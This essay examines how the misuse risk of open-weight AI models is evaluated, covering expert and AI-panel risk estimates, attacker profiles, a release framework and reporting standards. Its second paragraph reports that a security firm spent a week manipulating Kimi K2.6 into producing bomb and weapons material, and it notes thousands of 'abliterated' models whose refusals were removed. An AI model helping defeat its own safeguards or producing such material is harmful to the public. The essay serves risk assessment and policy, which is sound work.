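Records of real misuse would be better evidence than any trial, but they are much easier to collect for closed models. CBS News reports that Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and that it banned and reported their accounts. If the same people had used an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer would probably never have known. A lack of documented attacks with open-weight models is therefore weak evidence that few have happened.

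There is better evidence that people can get round the safeguards. According to CBS News, the security company Mindgard spent a week manipulating Kimi K2.6's instructions until the model produced material about bombs, chemical weapons and bioweapons. CBS News does not report whether anyone checked that the weapons instructions would work. Hugging Face also lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", which refers to models whose refusals someone has removed. That figure counts files, many of which may be variants of the same model, and does not show how many people use them for harm.

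Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in, a documented defensive benefit of an open-weight model. This is one case, and nobody has measured how often open-weight models provide such benefits.

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from October 2026, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to an AI-enabled terrorist attack, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions. Later events could show whether the researchers understood the danger, but the predictions can't provide a probability for deciding whether to release a model now.

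### Asking experts to fill the gaps

When evaluators can't measure a step between benchmark scores and real-world risk, they can ask experts to estimate it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses expert estimates for nine kinds of cyberattack, including phishing, ransomware and espionage.

For each scenario, the researchers first estimated the yearly damage without AI, using past cases and threat reports. They broke the attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They then asked how giving attackers a model that could solve particular benchmark tasks would change the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack. The tasks came from Cybench and from BountyBench, which tests models on flaws in real software.

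Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. They gave a best guess and a plausible range for each factor, discussed their reasons, and estimated again. This is a version of the Delphi method, a structured survey in which experts revise their answers after seeing those of others. With ten quantities and five tasks per benchmark, each expert had to make 50 estimates per round. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 make the estimates in the role of five different experts, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values.

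The researchers then drew many random values from the estimated ranges and multiplied them to get a distribution of total damage. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available in late 2025 raised the expected damage. It fell in the other two, which were espionage by top state agencies and ransomware against large companies.

The method partly explains the apparent fall. Claude sometimes estimated that AI tools would hinder the attackers, but it also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates. A narrower range that leaves out a small chance of enormous damage lowers the average, even if the most likely outcome stays the same. Because the four factors are multiplied together, a 10% fall in each lowers total damage by 34%.

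Claude's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as Claude's. Since eight of the nine scenarios have no human estimates, the results may be systematically too low. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

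The list of assumptions may be the most useful part of this work. Two people who disagree about total risk can see whether they disagree about the number of attackers or the chance of success, then look for evidence on that point, which the model itself does not provide.

### Can anyone check the estimates?

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested whether panels of AI models could replace human experts in this kind of study. To check the panels against known answers, they first hid one AI agent's score on a cyber benchmark and asked a panel to estimate it from other agents' scores. Panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, and their estimates correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98.

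This is impressive, but estimating one benchmark score from others is much easier than estimating how many criminals will use a model. The panels were also overconfident, as their plausible ranges contained the true score only 39–80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

Lorenz and Fritz also compared the AI panels with people. In an earlier study, two human panels had estimated an attacker's chance of developing working malware with help from a model that could solve certain Cybench tasks. The human panels differed from each other by 16.6 percentage points on average, while GPT-5.1 differed from one of them by 5. For a model that could solve the hardest task, the human and AI panels' estimates ranged from 38% to 82%, against a baseline of 25% without AI. The same benchmark result could therefore mean that the attacker's chance rises by about half or that it more than triples.

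Agreement with human experts does not show that an estimate is right, because the models may have learned the experts' mistakes. Lorenz and Fritz acknowledge that nobody can observe the true values of these quantities.

The biology trial provides a rare check on expert forecasts. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a survey of 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Hong and colleagues report that the forecast completion rates for the core tasks were 12% with the internet alone and 27% with AI. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. The forecast for the AI group was clearly too high, since the 95% interval for four successes in 77 reaches only about 13%. The predicted increase, a factor of 2.25, is less clearly wrong because it lies within the trial's wide interval.

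Experts badly misjudged this laboratory task, so their estimates of rare attacks deserve at least as much caution. But this was one trial, and experts could err in the opposite direction on cyberattacks.

### Describing the attacker

Experts may disagree partly because they imagine different attackers. Zhang proposes that evaluators describe the attacker before testing, using six attributes: technical skill with AI, knowledge of the dangerous field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

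Each attribute has four or five levels. The levels for money range from under $1,000 to $10 million or more, and those for time range from less than a day to more than six months. The levels can vary separately, so an evaluator could describe a small extremist group with little money and equipment but good scientific knowledge and plenty of time.

The number of attempts an evaluator should allow in a test depends on the attacker's time and computing budget. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt. Five attempts give an attacker about a 23% chance of at least one success, and 100 attempts give about a 99% chance. Reporting the 23% figure would be reasonable for someone with a day to spend, but badly misleading for a group with six months and a large computing budget.

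Zhang reviewed the safety policies of twelve developers and found that they varied widely in how much detail they gave about potential attackers. The start-up Magic described a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Microsoft referred to "low-skilled" actors, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker for either cyber or weapons risks. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had largely not published such descriptions.

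A clear attacker profile makes two evaluations easier to compare, but its six attributes cover only what attackers can do. They don't show how many such people exist or whether they want to cause harm, so the first two factors in the chain remain unknown.

### A framework written for open weights

In November 2026, the safety organisation Concordia AI and GLM's developer, Z.ai, published guidance on whether to release a model's weights. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) ask developers to consider four things together: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm.

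Capability in the framework includes what a well-resourced user could get the model to do by training it further. Before release, developers should therefore try to remove the safeguards and bring out dangerous skills themselves.

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A green model can be fully released if its risk stays acceptable even after modification. A yellow model needs restrictions, such as limiting access to approved researchers while the developer decides whether to release the weights. The developer suspends the release of a red model. One example of a staged release in the framework is GLM-5.3, which approved security partners tested before Z.ai published the weights. Z.ai helped write the framework, so this example is not an independent assessment of its conduct.

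The framework addresses better questions than a benchmark ranking does, but it leaves the hardest judgement to the developer. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" instead of a separate test for each of the four considerations, and give no formula for combining them. Two developers could therefore follow the same steps and put the same model in different zones.

Society's resilience is hard to account for when assessing a release, because it varies between countries and published weights reach all of them. The same release could be acceptable in a country with strong cyber defences and unacceptable in one without them. Judging it by the average country's defences would leave weaker countries exposed, while judging it by the weakest country's could block almost every release.

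A tampering test by one team gives a lower limit on what attackers could extract, rather than the upper limit that Tse and colleagues suggest, because another team might use a better method. It is still much more informative than testing only the released model.

The framework recommends lighter checks for open-weight models that are well behind the best closed models. This saves effort on models that probably add little risk, but a model can be months behind the frontier and still be dangerous. If closed models improve quickly, an open-weight model could qualify for lighter checks without becoming any less capable. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, and advise developers to review their thresholds periodically.

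### When the evidence is strong enough to act

Some people would restrict a dangerous capability before anyone has observed harm from it, mainly because waiting may be very harmful when nobody can recall the weights. Trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, by which time newer models were available. But tests can greatly overstate how much a model helps in practice, as the same trial suggests, and early restrictions would then impose burdens for little benefit.

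Others follow the marginal-risk argument and want evidence that a release would add harm before restricting it. This avoids treating every high score as an emergency. But if the evidence must be statistically significant, releases can end up being allowed by default, because small trials will usually miss even fairly large effects. The July 2026 letter in defence of open weights took a more limited position, conceding that the models have "real and distinct risks" but urging policymakers not to prohibit them.

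The letter's argument about access for defenders matters because releasing a model can reduce total damage even if it also helps attackers. Suppose cyberattacks already cause $1 million of damage a year, and a release would raise this to $1.1 million if defenders did not use the model. If defenders use it to prevent 15% of all the damage, the total falls to $935,000, which is less than before the release. They would need to prevent about 9% for the release to break even. An assessment that counts only the extra $100,000 would reach the wrong conclusion, and one that assumes defenders will benefit without estimating by how much could do the same.

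Zhang gives a reason to doubt the size of the benefit. An attacker needs only one successful exploit, whereas defenders have to guard against all of them and may not trust unreliable AI tools in important systems. Zhang also cites an early expert poll suggesting that attackers may have the advantage in the short term. The gains from defensive use also depend on the type of threat, since investigating hacked servers faster does not help stop a biological attack.

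These positions can be combined by applying them to different domains. In cybersecurity, attacks are common enough to provide data, so it is reasonable to ask for evidence of added harm and to count defensive gains. In biology, one success could be catastrophic and trials are still small, so a strong result on a well-designed test is a better reason than it would be in cybersecurity to delay a release while researchers investigate.

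### What a report has to include

Readers can judge these arguments only if evaluators publish enough detail. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, which they developed with 23 experts. It covers only how well a test is reported, so a poor test can still meet it. The researchers think it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity.

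The table pairs details from the standard with the conclusions they help support. The last column lists further evidence that benchmark reports don't normally contain.

| Conclusion | Details that STREAM asks for | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A beat B on this test | Number of tasks, scoring method, exact versions, number of runs, uncertainty | Matching conditions, ideally results for each task |
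| The model can do the real task | Threat model, example task and answer, how graders checked quality | Differences between the test and reality |
| The model can't do the real task | Result that would rule out the capability, elicitation, active safeguards, human baseline | Results after modification, for open weights |
| The model adds risk | Human or other comparison scores | Trials with people, plus estimates of attackers, attempts, defences and damage |
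| The release is acceptable | Overall conclusion, what would disprove it, disagreements about the results | Tolerable level of risk, expected benefits |

In their standard, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. They also ask whether the developer registered, before testing, the conditions that would disprove its conclusion. Otherwise, a developer can decide after a high score that the test was unrealistic, or after a low one that it was decisive. They also ask how long staff had to interpret the results before deployment, since even a careful test is of little use if the company releases the model before staff can interpret the results.

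The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI gives the number of ExploitBench tasks, the number of range attempts, the token limit and the main differences between the range and a real network. These details support its limited claim about weakly defended systems. But the assessment does not state what result would have ruled out a dangerous capability, or describe any effort to find Kimi K3's maximum performance, so the model's failures are not evidence enough to conclude that it is safe.

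Publishing everything could help an attacker, particularly in biology. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers withhold sensitive details from the public but show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the report.
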